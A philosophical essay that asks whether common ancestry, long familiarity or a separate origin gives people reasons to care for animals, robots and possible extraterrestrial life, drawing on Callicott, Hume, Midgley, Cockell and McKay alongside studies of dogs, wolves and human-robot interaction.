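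This works for someone who has the feeling. A person who learns that she belongs to a biotic community and feels nothing for it has learned only that she depends on it, which gives her a reason to be prudent. Callicott could reply that most people do have the feeling, but a duty ought to hold for the others too. The daughter who stops caring about her health may no longer have much reason to avoid cigarettes, but we would still say that a father who stops caring about his child has a reason to look after the child.

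Callicott, in *My Reply*, adds that reason can't be the sole source of morality, because reason could have evolved only among animals already living in close social groups, which needed some rudimentary ethics. He may be right about the order in which the two evolved, but that doesn't show which of them justifies a duty. His comparison of the moral sentiments with fear is more useful here. Natural selection gave people the capacity for fear without fixing everything they would fear, so they can learn to fear germs and gamma rays. He says they can learn in the same way to respect human rights, animal rights and biotic communities, which their remote ancestors knew nothing about.

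That reply helps explain how people could come to accept the land ethic, but it also makes it harder to say that human concern must stop at the edge of the Earth. If people can learn to respect an ecosystem, which has no feelings and no face, they can presumably learn to respect a Martian microbe. Callicott's premise that duties come from belonging to the same community still excludes the microbe, but the evolution of the moral sentiments doesn't establish that premise.

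### The land ethic on Mars

In his 1986 essay *Moral Considerability and Extraterrestrial Life*, Callicott accepted that the land ethic doesn't cover life on other planets. Life that began elsewhere would share no ancestor with us and would play no part in the economy of nature on Earth, so neither of his grounds would apply. He still thought people had reason enough to treat such life with respect, because discovering it could transform how they understand themselves and their own planet. But that reason concerns what the microbe could do for humans, so on this view the microbe is more like the valuable painting than like the person.

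Richard York (2005), in *Toward a Martian Land Ethic*, argues that a land ethic should extend beyond Earth. He distinguishes two arguments for a land ethic on Earth. One appeals to self-interest, since people who ruin the ecosystems they live on ruin themselves. York accepts that this argument doesn't protect other worlds, because nobody's survival depends on them. The other is that living things and the natural world have worth of their own. If that is the real basis of the land ethic, York says, applying it only on Earth would be unjustified. He thinks life of independent origin must be valued the same as ours, even if it is only microbial, and that lifeless landscapes may deserve protection too.

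York's practical proposals are cautious. He would have space agencies sterilise probes thoroughly and keep orbiting spacecraft from crashing on worlds that may have life. NASA had already taken a similar precaution at the end of the Galileo mission, when it steered the probe into Jupiter so that it couldn't hit the moon Europa, which may have an ocean under its ice. York is less impressed by a proposal to set aside parks on Mars where no uncrewed craft could land, because dust storms could carry earthly microbes into them from anywhere else on the planet.

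York reaches his wider conclusion by dropping the part of the land ethic that made it relational. Leopold and Callicott start from our membership of a community, whereas York starts from the worth of living things, which doesn't depend on who is related to whom. He asserts this worth without arguing for it, so someone who thinks that only sentient beings have moral standing has no reason to agree with him about microbes. But his argument does raise a problem for Callicott. If an earthly ecosystem has value only because it is ours, a visitor from another planet who destroyed it would wrong only the people and animals who live there, which most environmentalists would find hard to accept.

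A defender of the relational view might compromise by saying that people have a duty not to wreck any biotic community, and further duties to their own. Martian microbes that depend on one another make up a biotic community, and people could respect it without belonging to it, as a patriot can respect other countries. This position is attractive, but the duty not to wreck the Martian community has to come from what biotic communities are like, wherever they are, because we aren't members of that one.

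Millstein's wide sense of dependence could also bring beings with whom we share no evolutionary history into our community, but with an odd result. If a species depends on us whenever our actions affect its future, Martian microbes would begin to depend on us, and so join our community, when we landed a dirty spacecraft among them and began to destroy them. It makes more sense to say that the crew should have cleaned the spacecraft beforehand.

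At first, the stranded extraterrestrial has no stronger claim to our care than the microbes do. On the night it arrives, it belongs to neither the biotic community nor any human society. Callicott's second priority rule only ranks duties that people already have through their communities, so it doesn't create a duty to the visitor, even though the visitor's interest in staying alive is stronger than anyone's interest in a quiet evening. In time, the visitor might join a community with us. Hume thought that the boundaries of justice widen as separate societies deal with one another for "mutual convenience and advantage", and he didn't say that they must have a common ancestor. But those dealings would take some months, so they wouldn't give us a reason to feed the visitor when it arrives hungry.

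### Changing one another

The land ethic is about whole communities, most of whose members have had little direct effect on human evolution. Perhaps species that have shaped humans, and that humans have shaped in turn, have a stronger claim to our care. For example, farmers bred cattle for milk, and in several herding populations natural selection spread gene variants that let adults digest it.

Malaria parasites have also shaped us. Where malaria is common, natural selection has kept the sickle-cell gene variant common too, because one copy protects against severe malaria, although two copies cause a serious disease. The parasites, in turn, have evolved ways round human defences. Head lice live only on people and have adapted closely to human hair. Nobody thinks we should look after malaria parasites or lice because we evolved together. So co-evolution by itself gives no reason to care.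 Anyone who thinks it matters for cattle or dogs needs to say what else is present, and the obvious candidate is mutual benefit.

Callicott once treated farm animals as little more than human products, with no place in a healthy biotic community. In a 1988 article, which he revisited in *‘Back Together Again’ Again* (Callicott 1998), he tried to reconcile environmental ethics with concern for animals. He placed domestic animals in what Mary Midgley calls the mixed community of humans and animals, and proposed that they have a kind of evolved, unspoken social contract with people. Over thousands of years, animals supplied meat, milk, wool and work, and people supplied food, shelter and protection from predators. As Callicott understands this contract, it allows people to eat animals, but factory farming breaks it by treating animals as machines and denying them the decent life they are owed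 in return.

The contract would support something close to an obligation of care, since farmers have to feed and shelter their animals, not just leave them alone. It also explains why people might owe a sheep more than they owe a wild deer with the same capacity to suffer.

The usual objection to seeing domestication as a contract is that animals could not have consented. Clare Palmer, in *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract* (1997), argued that the parties to a contract must be able to understand its terms and free to refuse them. The wild ancestors of sheep were neither. Some animals may have started living near people of their own accord, as wolves perhaps did when they scavenged around camps, but an animal that comes for scraps hasn't agreed that people may breed its descendants for slaughter. Many of those descendants can't withdraw either, because breeding has made them unable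 to live without people.

Defenders can say that the contract is a metaphor, or that it describes terms the animals would accept if they could understand them. Political philosophers often defend social contracts this way, since few citizens ever signed one. But then our obligations depend on whether the terms are fair. We could ask what terms would be fair to a newly arrived extraterrestrial, or to any other being whose life we control, without knowing whether our ancestors lived with its ancestors.

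Domestication can also increase a species' numbers without benefiting its members. More than twenty billion chickens are alive at any time, but a hen in a cramped cage gains nothing from that. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, even if it makes every individual miserable. To judge whether the bargain has been good for hens, we have to look at how they live. Where breeding has left animals helpless, the people who bred them may be responsible for that helplessness, but this is a separate reason to care for them and doesn't depend on any bargain.

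### Dogs, wolves and the capacity to bond

Dogs are the strongest case for the view that evolving together creates obligations. They have lived with people for at least 15,000 years, and many owners say that they and their dogs love each other. Biologists have tried to find out how much of this bond evolved.

Miho Nagasawa and colleagues (2015), in *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds*, studied oxytocin, a hormone involved in the bond between mothers and infants. They put 30 dogs in a room with their owners for half an hour, did the same with 11 wolves and people who had raised them, and measured oxytocin in urine before and after. Eight of the dogs spent much longer than the rest looking into their owners' eyes. Oxytocin rose in those dogs and in their owners, but not in the other pairs. The wolves hardly looked into people's eyes. In a second experiment, the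 researchers sprayed oxytocin into dogs' noses. Female dogs then looked at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin rose too, though they had been given none. Male dogs showed no such effect.

The researchers concluded that gazing at each other raises oxytocin in dogs and people, which leads to more gazing, and that this loop evolved during domestication. The evidence for the loop is weak. The first result comes from eight dogs, and the second appeared in only one sex. The team didn't give wolves the spray, and wolves may avoid eye contact because they use a stare as a threat. Sarah Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2019) later measured oxytocin in dogs and people who had spent time together, and found no reliable rise in either. Even if the loop is real, dogs may have evolved to make use of a response that people already had, since human parents probably responded to an infant's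 gaze long before there were dogs.

In *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, Juliane Kaminski and colleagues (2019) dissected the heads of six dogs and four wolves and found that their facial muscles were nearly the same, except around the eyes. All the dogs had a muscle that raises the inner eyebrow, while the wolves had only a few fibres and some connective tissue in its place. The researchers also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine wolves for two minutes each with a stranger, and the dogs raised their inner eyebrows more often and more strongly. This movement makes a dog's eyes look larger and sadder, rather like a child's. Kaminski and colleagues suggest that people preferred dogs that could do it, and so bred more of them.

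Ten heads is a small sample, and later dissections count against this explanation. Patrick Cunningham and colleagues (2024) found the eyebrow muscle in coyotes, and Heather Smith and colleagues (2024) found it well developed in African wild dogs. Nobody bred either animal for its expression. The ancestors of dogs and wolves may have had the muscle, and wolves may have lost most of it. People could still have favoured dogs that used it.

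If people did breed dogs to look at them sadly, that would explain why we feel for such dogs, but it wouldn't show that we owe them more. The same is true of companion animals bred for large eyes. Dogs with stiller faces need homes just as much as other dogs, but a study in British shelters found that dogs were adopted sooner if they raised their eyebrows more often.

Animals may not need an evolutionary history with humans to bond with them. For *Human-directed attachment behavior in wolves*, Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues (2022) had the same people hand-raise ten wolves and twelve Alaskan huskies in the same way from the age of ten days. At 23 weeks, each animal took a test that psychologists devised for human infants, in which a familiar person and a stranger take turns entering and leaving an unfamiliar room. The wolves, like the dogs, greeted the familiar person more warmly and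 stayed closer to her. The wolves also paced nervously during the test, but they paced less when she was in the room.

In an earlier study, by contrast, József Topál and colleagues (2005) gave a similar test to hand-raised wolf pups at 16 weeks and found that, unlike dog puppies, they showed no clear attachment to the person who had raised them. The two studies raised and tested their animals differently, both were small, and the newer one used only one breed of dog. Liking a familiar person also doesn't prove attachment. The wolves in the newer study may have learned that she brought food, although that wouldn't easily explain why her presence calmed them. The safest conclusion is that some wolves can form something like a bond with a person who raises them. Domestication may have made such bonds quicker to form and more common, but some capacity for them probably existed before it.

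The capacity to bond does affect what people owe an animal. A dog that has become attached to its owner suffers when she abandons it, and it needs company as well as food and shelter. But the reason to care for it is the effect on the dog, and that reason applies equally to a hand-raised wolf that pines for the person who fed it. The wolf's ancestors may have spent thousands of years avoiding people, yet it became attached in about five months to a few humans who fed it, handled it and came back every day.

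## Does long familiarity give us a reason to care?

A wolf can become attached within months to someone who feeds and handles it, although its ancestors kept away from people. If such ties don't need an evolutionary history, perhaps our reason to care comes from time spent together. We could then have reason to care about unrelated beings too, since anything that can live near people may in time become familiar to them.

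### Being bound to a being and knowing what it needs

Familiarity could matter in two ways. It might mean that we owe a being more than we owe a stranger with the same needs. Or it might only let us learn what the being needs, so that our help works. For years, people in Britain who had good reason to feed hungry hedgehogs put out bread and milk, not knowing that hedgehogs can't digest cow's milk properly and get ill from it.

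Suppose a tortoise has lived in a woman's garden for thirty years. She knows what it eats and how it looks when it is unwell, and this afternoon it is healthy, fed and needs nothing from her. An animal of a kind she has never seen is lying at her gate, gasping. She has a strong reason to help it, though she can't tell whether to wet its skin or keep it dry.

This doesn't show that her thirty years with the tortoise don't matter, because she may have a standing duty to it that requires nothing of her today. A fairer test keeps the animals' needs and her knowledge the same. Her tortoise and a stranger's tortoise catch the same disease, and she has only enough medicine for one. Most people would say that she may treat her own first, and many would say that she should. Her knowledge would help her treat either animal equally well, so it can't explain why hers may come first.

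Knowledge can also exist without goodwill. A rat-catcher may understand rats better than most people who keep them as pets, and he uses that knowledge to kill them. But documented familiarity can affect who ought to help. Someone who knows the cure is in the same position as the man at the bar who knows about the poison, and Indigenous communities often have this kind of knowledge about particular species and places. Nobody has it about the stranded extraterrestrial, so on the first night its hosts would have to watch it closely and try things cautiously. This gives them a reason to be careful about how they help, but not a reason to refuse.

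### Hume on sympathy

David Hume gave the classic account of why we feel more for those we know. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), sympathy is the process by which we come to feel what another person feels. We notice signs such as a cry or a grimace and infer the feeling behind them. At first we have only an idea of that feeling, but if the idea becomes lively enough, it turns into the feeling itself, and we wince at someone else's pain.

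Hume thinks this liveliness comes from our constant, vivid awareness of ourselves, which spreads to whatever we connect with ourselves. Likeness, physical nearness, blood relationship and acquaintance all make the connection easier. We therefore feel most for people who resemble us, live close by and have known us a long time. An extraterrestrial that landed nearby would at first have only physical nearness in its favour.

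Acquaintance can produce affection without any other tie. Hume, in *Of the love of relations*, remarks that we prefer a companion we know well to strangers whose merits are plainly greater. He adds that someone who moves to a city he dislikes will often grow fond of it, even if he knows only its streets and buildings. But nobody owes a street anything for its own sake, so becoming fond of something through habit doesn't show that we owe it anything. Hume also says that acquaintance always makes animals love people or one another, and that an ox shut in a park with horses will keep them company until it can join other oxen.

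This account of sympathy creates a difficulty for Hume, who thinks that our moral judgements come from sympathy. If sympathy weakens with distance, it seems our judgements should too, yet we approve of the same virtues in China as in England. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume answers that we correct for our position, as we do with sight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure from twenty paces, but we don't conclude that it has become less beautiful. Similarly, a man may feel more love for his faithful servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, without judging the servant to be the better man. To make such judgements, we take up "steady and general points of view" and consider how someone's character affects the people who deal with him, whether or not we know them. Without such a shared viewpoint, Hume says, we would constantly contradict one another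 and could hardly discuss character.

The correction applies to judgements of character. It doesn't require anyone to love strangers as much as friends, and Hume thinks people rarely could, but it does bear on how we treat strangers. If a man finds the extraterrestrial on his doorstep and shuts the door, and we judge him by his effect on those he deals with, we should think him callous, even though we have never met the visitor either.

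Applying Hume's account to an extraterrestrial raises a harder problem. He assumes that we can find a parallel in ourselves for any feeling in another person, because human minds are so alike. If the visitor shows distress by changing colour or giving off a smell, we may not notice that anything is wrong. The general point of view can correct for weak sympathy only when we have some idea of what the other is feeling. Familiarity would help by teaching us to recognise the visitor's signs of distress.

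### Creatures too weak to resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that strictly speaking we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing that we wanted for ourselves. Hume holds that rules of justice, such as those protecting property, exist because they are useful to society, and that society requires some equality between its members. Where one side has all the power, he argues, such rules would be useless and nobody would adopt them.

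Hume says that this is plainly our situation with animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority over American Indians tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position toward the Indians, and to throw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, understandably calls the paragraph controversial. Hume evidently disapproves of what the Europeans did, but on his theory the only reason they were wrong to abandon justice is that the Indians were not weak enough. Most people would say that weakness makes the protection of justice more necessary.

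Hume says we owe gentle treatment to the creatures he imagines living among us, apparently because they can suffer from what we do. That would be equally true of creatures we met yesterday, and he doesn't say that the duty depends on our having got used to them. A single extraterrestrial without weapons or allies would be in much the same position. Hume's view would then require us to treat it gently from the moment it arrived, but would give it no right to keep its spacecraft if we wanted to take it.

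Hume's "gentle usage" may not amount to an obligation of care, since the phrase could mean no more than avoiding cruelty. But he also says that our compassion and kindness would be the only limit on our power over these creatures, and a kind person would feed a starving guest as well as avoid hurting them. So humanity in Hume's sense probably includes some help, though he doesn't say how much.

### Midgley's mixed community

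Mary Midgley, a British philosopher, thought that animals had always been part of human society, whereas Hume excludes them because they can't resist us. In *Animals and Why They Matter* (1983), she observed that every human community has included animals, and she called the result the mixed community. McElwain explains in *The Mixed Community* (2016) that she thought people could tame animals because both were social. The animals could read social signals, learn to obey particular people and form bonds with them.

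Midgley accepts that species really differ, and that people have to notice the differences to treat an animal well. But she thinks we cross the boundary between species easily, especially as children. She compares it to a tall wire fence that adults on official business can't get past, but that the young of several species scurry through because it is full of holes near the ground.

Midgley also uses familiarity as evidence that animals have feelings, against some behaviourists who held that such feelings are hidden from us and may not exist. She adds to the usual evidence from behaviour and nervous systems a history of dealings with animals that succeeded because we recognised their feelings. A rider who couldn't tell when a horse was frightened would soon fall off. Even people who exploit animals rely on this understanding, and Midgley thinks cruelty does too, since people get little satisfaction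 from tormenting an object that can't feel. Her point about cruelty confirms that people can understand an animal's feelings without caring about them.

Midgley allows nearness to count in its own right. She says kinship and other kinds of "social nearness", including nearness in species, can give us special duties, even overriding ones. In her view, a moral theory that ignored these bonds would leave out much of what matters in the lives of social animals like us. But she does not treat nearness as the only consideration or the supreme one, because a theory that always put special bonds first could become a form of egoism. She therefore rejects the picture of morality as concentric circles in which the inner ones always take priority. A stranger's claim can outweigh a friend's if the stranger's need is much greater.

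Midgley has two further reasons for thinking that we can put those close to us first and still care about strangers. First, priority matters most in sharp competition, as when a lifeboat has too few places, and she thinks such competition is rare. Second, she argues that compassion, like love, is "a capacity which grows by use", so caring about animals doesn't leave less compassion for people. This second point is plausible about feelings but less so about money. A man who spends two thousand pounds on an operation for his cat can't give that money to a refugee charity. Such conflicts are common even when no life depends on them, and Midgley gives little help with settling them.

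Henderson (2012), in *Relational Approaches to Animal Ethics and the Intuition of Differential Obligations*, makes a similar complaint. Midgley doesn't say what makes someone near enough, why nearness matters morally, or which other considerations can outweigh it. Without those answers, we can't use her view to work out how much we owe in a particular case. But it does rule out the mistake of assuming that a stranger with lower priority has no claim at all.

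Members of the mixed community don't have to share an ancestor. An extraterrestrial from a social species, able to learn our signals and form attachments, could join as wolves once did. A solitary one might never be able to, and the Martian microbe certainly couldn't. For them, the case for care depends entirely on Midgley's insistence that beings outside the community have claims too.

### Three rabbits

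Henderson tests these views on three rabbits, each with a badly broken leg. One is a wild rabbit that a hiker finds two days into a week-long trek. Another is a feral rabbit in a neighbourhood park. The third is a pet, hurt when the furnace startled it while its owner was cleaning its cage. All three are in the same pain and will die without help, and none of the accidents was anyone's fault. The common intuition is that the owner must help her pet, even if it makes her late for a charity benefit, and that the hiker would do well to help the wild rabbit but has no strong duty to. People disagree about the rabbit in the park.

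Familiarity does not seem to explain this, even though the owner knows her pet and the hiker has only just met the wild rabbit. Suppose the owner brought her rabbit home this morning, but has watched a wild rabbit from her kitchen window for five years and knows all its habits. She still seems to have a stronger duty to the new pet than to the wild rabbit she knows better.

Keith Burgess-Jackson's *Doing Right by Our Animal Companions* (1998) offers an explanation that fits the changed cases. He compares keepers of companion animals with parents, who are responsible for the children they bring into their lives. On Henderson's account of his argument, a person who takes an animal into her home closes off its other ways of meeting its needs, since it can no longer forage, find a mate or look for a better home. Because she has made it vulnerable, she has a duty to provide for it. This full obligation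 of care begins on the first day, before she and the animal know each other.

Burgess-Jackson limits these duties to individuals who take on an animal voluntarily. Henderson objects that a man whose contraception fails still has duties to his child, so someone might also have duties to an animal she unintentionally made dependent. On either view, the argument would cover an unrelated being. If officials locked the extraterrestrial in a laboratory, where it couldn't look for its own food, they would have to feed it from the first day.

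A shared past may still give us more reason to care. Imagine a man who kept a dog for ten years, then moved abroad and found it a good home. Later he hears that the dog needs an operation its new owners can't afford. He no longer controls its life, and the dog may have forgotten him. Yet he seems to have more reason to contribute than a stranger who reads about the dog in a newspaper. Perhaps he owes it some loyalty for ten years of company. As with the drowning friend, though, their history only strengthens a reason that the stranger also has.

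### Who gets to be familiar?

People often choose to live with animals they find appealing. A shelter dog with an expressive face finds a home sooner, and then has years to become familiar to someone. If familiarity strengthens an animal's claim to care, the dog's looks help it get both a home and a stronger claim, while dogs with duller faces are disadvantaged on both counts. Hens in a closed shed do even worse, because hardly anyone gets to know them.

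Sözmen (2015), in *Relations and Moral Obligations towards Other Animals*, raises a version of this worry about relational theories in general. Supporters of these theories use relations to add detail to what we owe some animals, such as pets, but the same appeal to relations often serves to excuse us from helping others, such as wild animals. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, gives another reason for suspicion. Thinkers in different times and places have found it obvious that they had special obligations to people of their own religion or race.

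A defender of familiarity can answer, as Wertheimer does for species, that favouring some beings needn't mean denying consideration to the rest. But extra care for some takes time and money that others may need more, and we can't work out from familiarity how much we owe those others.

Sözmen proposes starting from the encounter with another being rather than from a history with it. She draws on two twentieth-century Jewish philosophers, Martin Buber and Emmanuel Levinas. Buber distinguished treating another as an It, a thing with certain properties, from addressing it as a You. A person who addresses another as a You finds that she is called on to respond to the other's situation, and she becomes a moral agent by responding. Levinas held that the other person is "infinitely foreign" and that we are responsible for her before we understand her. Sözmen concludes that meeting a being in need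 face to face is enough to ground many duties to help it, even without previous acquaintance or membership in a common group. We still have to learn about its capacities to know what to do.

Levinas was unsure whether animals have a face in his sense. Still, Sözmen's proposal suits the extraterrestrial's first night much better than familiarity does, because it requires only a meeting. Its weakness is that meetings also depend on luck. The hens in the shed need help whether or not anyone opens the door, and it would be odd if a farmer could avoid a duty to them by never looking inside.

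### Does contact change what people think they owe?

Even if familiarity isn't the basis of a duty, it might make people more likely to recognise one. Elizabeth Paul and James Serpell (1993) found that British students who had grown up with more pets were also more concerned about the welfare of other animals. This fits the idea that living with pets leads people to care about other animals. But families who care about animals may be more likely both to keep pets and to teach their children kindness, so the pets may not have caused the concern.

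Robots allow cleaner experiments, because researchers can control what the robot does. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children, aged 9, 12 and 15, spend about fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which a hidden operator controlled. An experimenter then put Robovie in a closet while it protested that this was unfair. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said Robovie had feelings, could be their friend and should be treated fairly. They also thought people could buy and sell it, and that it wasn't entitled to pay or a vote. So along with their friendliness, the children believed they owed Robovie something, but much less than they would owe a human friend. The study had no comparison group of children who hadn't met Robovie, so we can't tell how much of this came from meeting it.

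Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had 85 participants work with a small robot that behaved either sociably or like a machine, then gave them the chance to switch it off. The robot begged about half of them not to. Of the 43 who heard the plea, 13 left it on, significantly more than among those who heard no plea. People liked the robot more when it had been sociable, but they hesitated longest when it had acted like a machine and then pleaded. The researchers suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression these participants had formed. Some of those who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to go against its will, which is closer to a moral reason than liking is. Others were curious or afraid of doing something wrong.

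Researchers studying conversational AI have measured users' attachment to it more often than their sense of obligation. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more each day reported more emotional dependence on it, more loneliness and less contact with other people. Because participants decided how much to use it, loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. The study measured the chatbot's effects on its users, and people can depend on something emotionally without believing they owe it anything.

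Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 American adults whether ChatGPT has experiences, which bears on whether we owe it care. About two thirds gave it at least some capacity for experience, and people who used it more often gave higher ratings. Those users' familiarity may count for less than a rider's familiarity with a horse, whose behavior can reveal the rider's mistakes. A chatbot that has learned from human writing can talk fluently about feelings whether or not it has any, so months of conversation may do little to correct a user who is wrong.

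## Does it matter morally if a living thing has a separate origin?

Nobody has yet found life with an origin separate from ours. But space agencies have looked for microbes on Mars since 1976, when two Viking landers tested its soil, and scientists and philosophers have begun to discuss how we should treat any life we find. Some of them accept a form of originism, the view that a separate origin by itself changes how much we owe a living thing. An originist could hold that we owe it less, or that we owe it more.

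### Different chemistry

Life with a separate origin might have a quite different biochemistry from ours. Amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth makes its proteins almost entirely from the left-handed ones. A Martian microbe might use the right-handed ones, or have no proteins at all. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell (2007) argues in *Originism* that a difference in biochemistry is not in itself a moral reason to treat such a microbe differently. This seems right, because if two animals were in equal pain, nobody would think one animal's pain less bad because its proteins were mirror images of the other's.

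Two years earlier, in *Duties to Extraterrestrial Microscopic Organisms*, Cockell (2005) had proposed an ethic that treats related and unrelated life identically. Under this ethic, which he called "teloempathy", any organism with interests counts morally. He uses "interests" so broadly that a bacterium has them if it swims towards nutrients and away from harmful chemicals, as many do. A critic can reply that even if a bacterium swims towards sugar, reaching the sugar may not matter to it.

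Even if bacteria have interests, we can't avoid killing them, since we kill huge numbers whenever we wash our hands. Cockell, in *Planetary protection*, accepts that for individual microbes his ethic "can only be theoretical", though he thinks that communities of microbes have value too. Some philosophers would say that a duty nobody can carry out is not a duty. A weaker version might survive this objection if each microbe gives us only a slight reason not to kill it, which almost any human need outweighs. An explorer on Mars who can't help killing a few microbes could then still have a duty not to wipe out a colony. An obligation of care is much harder to defend, because if we had to help everything that swims towards its food, we would also have to help the microbes in every pond on Earth.

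Cockell gives reasons why we might still treat life with a separate origin as special. One is that a second example would help biologists tell which features any life would have and which are accidents of our own history, which is hard to tell from a single origin. Another is prudence, because we could badly misjudge the worth of something so unfamiliar, and special protection would guard against that mistake.

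Neither reason makes a separate origin matter in itself. The scientific reason is to preserve the microbes as a source of information, so it would allow researchers to kill as many as they liked if enough survived to study. The argument from prudence depends on our ignorance, and a very strange relative might puzzle us as much as an unrelated organism would. Prudence also supports restraint much better than it supports help. Someone who knows nothing about Martian microbes can be fairly sure that boiling them would harm them, but not that watering them would help. The astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch has suggested that the Viking landers may have killed Martian microbes by adding water to their soil.

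Cockell thinks originism most likely comes from our lack of a coherent definition of life. If we can't say what life is, we may not know whether an unfamiliar thing from another planet is alive. He suggests that thinking about this could help us decide how to treat viruses, which evolve but can reproduce only inside cells. Biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive and where they came from. When the World Health Organization declared in 1980 that smallpox was gone, two laboratories kept samples of the virus. People who want to keep the samples usually cite vaccines and research, and hardly anyone thinks that destroying them would wrong the virus. The harm it did may explain some of this indifference, but few people worry about harmless viruses either. It would be surprising if learning that viruses had a separate origin changed their minds.

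### Our own family of life

The chemist Michael Mautner, in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), puts our own kind of life first. He describes all life on Earth as one family that descends from a common ancestor and reproduces through the same cycle, in which genes carry the instructions for proteins and the proteins help to copy the genes. He calls an ethic that values this cycle for its own sake "biotic", and one that also tries to spread it as widely as possible "panbiotic". In his view, belonging to life gives humans the purpose of safeguarding and spreading it.

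Mautner would begin by sending microbes, spores and the cysts of tiny animals to other solar systems. These might harm any life already there. He asks in reply whether we should accept the certain end of our own family of life to avoid a small chance of interfering with life that may not exist. To reduce that chance, he would aim at young solar systems, where life has probably not had time to start, and seed only a few hundred, leaving hundreds of billions of stars untouched. He thinks that if the microbes did meet local life, the two might merge into a new biology, and that either way "life will benefit".

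The local life might not benefit at all, since the newcomers could starve it out. Mautner's claim makes sense if we care only about how much life there is, but then we have no reason to prefer our own. He also argues that self-propagation is the purpose of life because all organisms behave as if they were pursuing it, but alien microbes would presumably behave the same way. The remaining argument is that we may put our own family first, but the case of the seventh cousin at the door suggests that kinship stops justifying this preference long before we get to relatives as distant as bacteria.

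It isn't clear that Mautner defines his family of life by descent. He would allow engineers to give organisms new amino acids and new letters in their DNA, as long as the organisms still reproduced through genes and proteins. But he thinks that biological life would be lost if robots replaced humans, so he wants control to stay with biological brains. This suggests that membership in the family depends on how a thing reproduces. Life that began separately on another planet would then seem to qualify if it also used genes and proteins, while descendants of ours that no longer used them would not. Cockell's point that biochemistry makes no moral difference in itself would then count against Mautner's view.

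Mautner's programme also wouldn't involve much care for the microbes. Many would probably die on the journey or soon after landing, and he could still count a mission as a success if a few survived and multiplied. He describes a duty to promote a process, which doesn't require anyone to attend to the needs of a particular living thing.

### Why a second genesis might deserve more

Carl Sagan wrote in *Cosmos* (1980) that if there is life on Mars, we should leave the planet to it, even if the Martians are only microbes. Christopher McKay, a planetary scientist at NASA, went further in a 1990 essay, arguing that Martian life would have a right to exist and that we would have an obligation to help it spread and become stable. Mars is now so cold and dry that any surviving microbes may be confined to a few sheltered places, so caring for them might one day mean warming the whole planet.

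McKay later suggested that life might have extraordinary value because it had a separate origin. Martian microbes would lack this value if their ancestors had come from Earth on a meteorite. In McKay's view, being unrelated to us strengthens a living thing's claim to our care, rather than removing it as in the genealogical argument.

*Protecting and Expanding the Richness and Diversity of Life* (Randolph and McKay, 2011) proposes the broader principle stated in its title. Randolph and McKay want it to guide COSPAR, the international committee that sets rules to stop spacecraft carrying life from one world to another. The rules are based on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and their main purpose so far has been to protect future research. Randolph and McKay hold that every organism, including a microbe, has value in itself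 because it is alive, as we are. They describe this value as a baseline of respect, which permits killing only for a good reason.

Randolph and McKay also apply the principle to Mars. Ultraviolet light would kill microbes from Earth on the surface or keep them dormant inside the equipment, so spacecraft that stay there wouldn't need full sterilisation. Equipment that enters caves or underground water would need much more thorough cleaning. If explorers found living things in a cave, they would have to observe them without touching them until they understood what the organisms needed. They could then take samples home, provided that this didn't threaten the survival of the species or the ecosystem. Randolph and McKay add that people must kill some organisms on Earth to eat and stay healthy, but nobody has to go to Mars, so any killing there is a choice. This is a good reason for explorers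 to be careful, and it applies equally if the microbes are related to us.

One of their main arguments is a "cosmic Golden Rule", that we should treat weaker extraterrestrials as we would want stronger ones to treat us. They imagine powerful visitors who reached Earth several billion years ago, when life here was just beginning. We would want those visitors to have left that life undisturbed, since otherwise we might never have existed. But we want this for our own sake, and our wishes don't show what the visitors owed to the microbes. Similarly, many of us may be glad that nobody deflected the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs, because mammals did so well afterwards, but it doesn't follow that saving the dinosaurs would have been wrong.

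Randolph and McKay point out that, from a Martian point of view, life on Earth would be the second genesis. This weakens the idea that a separate origin makes a living thing more valuable. Martian life would be exactly as unrelated to us as we are to it, so any value that came from being unrelated would apply equally to both. A difference in numbers is a more promising reason to value Martian life more. If all Martian life were in one cave, destroying it would end a whole kind of life, whereas killing the bacteria on a spacecraft would not.

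Something can be worth protecting without having moral standing. People go to great trouble to protect a valuable painting, for example, though it has no standing. This explains why engineers may sterilise a spacecraft, killing microbes distantly related to us to protect unrelated Martian life that may not exist. They needn't suppose that a Martian microbe has higher moral standing than one from Earth.

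But if life had begun separately on fifty nearby worlds, losing one of those origins would seem less bad than if it were the only one, even though it would be just as separate from ours. And if Martian microbes were related to us but had lived apart for three billion years and become unlike anything on Earth, they would seem to deserve much of the same protection. So most of the extra claim to protection comes from being rare and distinctive, which a separate origin makes likely but doesn't guarantee. McKay could reply that losing even one world in fifty would end an entire history of life, which is worse than losing one more species on Earth. That is plausible, but the reply still depends on how much variety would disappear.

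Variety can also be a poor guide when individuals are in danger. The philosopher Kelly Smith imagines himself dying of thirst in a lifeboat with his son and his dog, Cleo. He thinks Cleo must go overboard, because only rational beings have intrinsic value. Randolph and McKay agree that Cleo would have to go as a last resort. They say this wouldn't harm the diversity of life, since there are plenty of dogs. But there are also eight billion people, so losing one of them wouldn't harm it either. If an astronaut on Mars could survive only by using the water that the last Martian microbes lived in, the goal of diversity would seem to favour the microbes. Randolph and McKay could decide this case as they decide the lifeboat case, by asking who is more valuable to humans. But then protecting diversity isn't the overriding goal they say it is.

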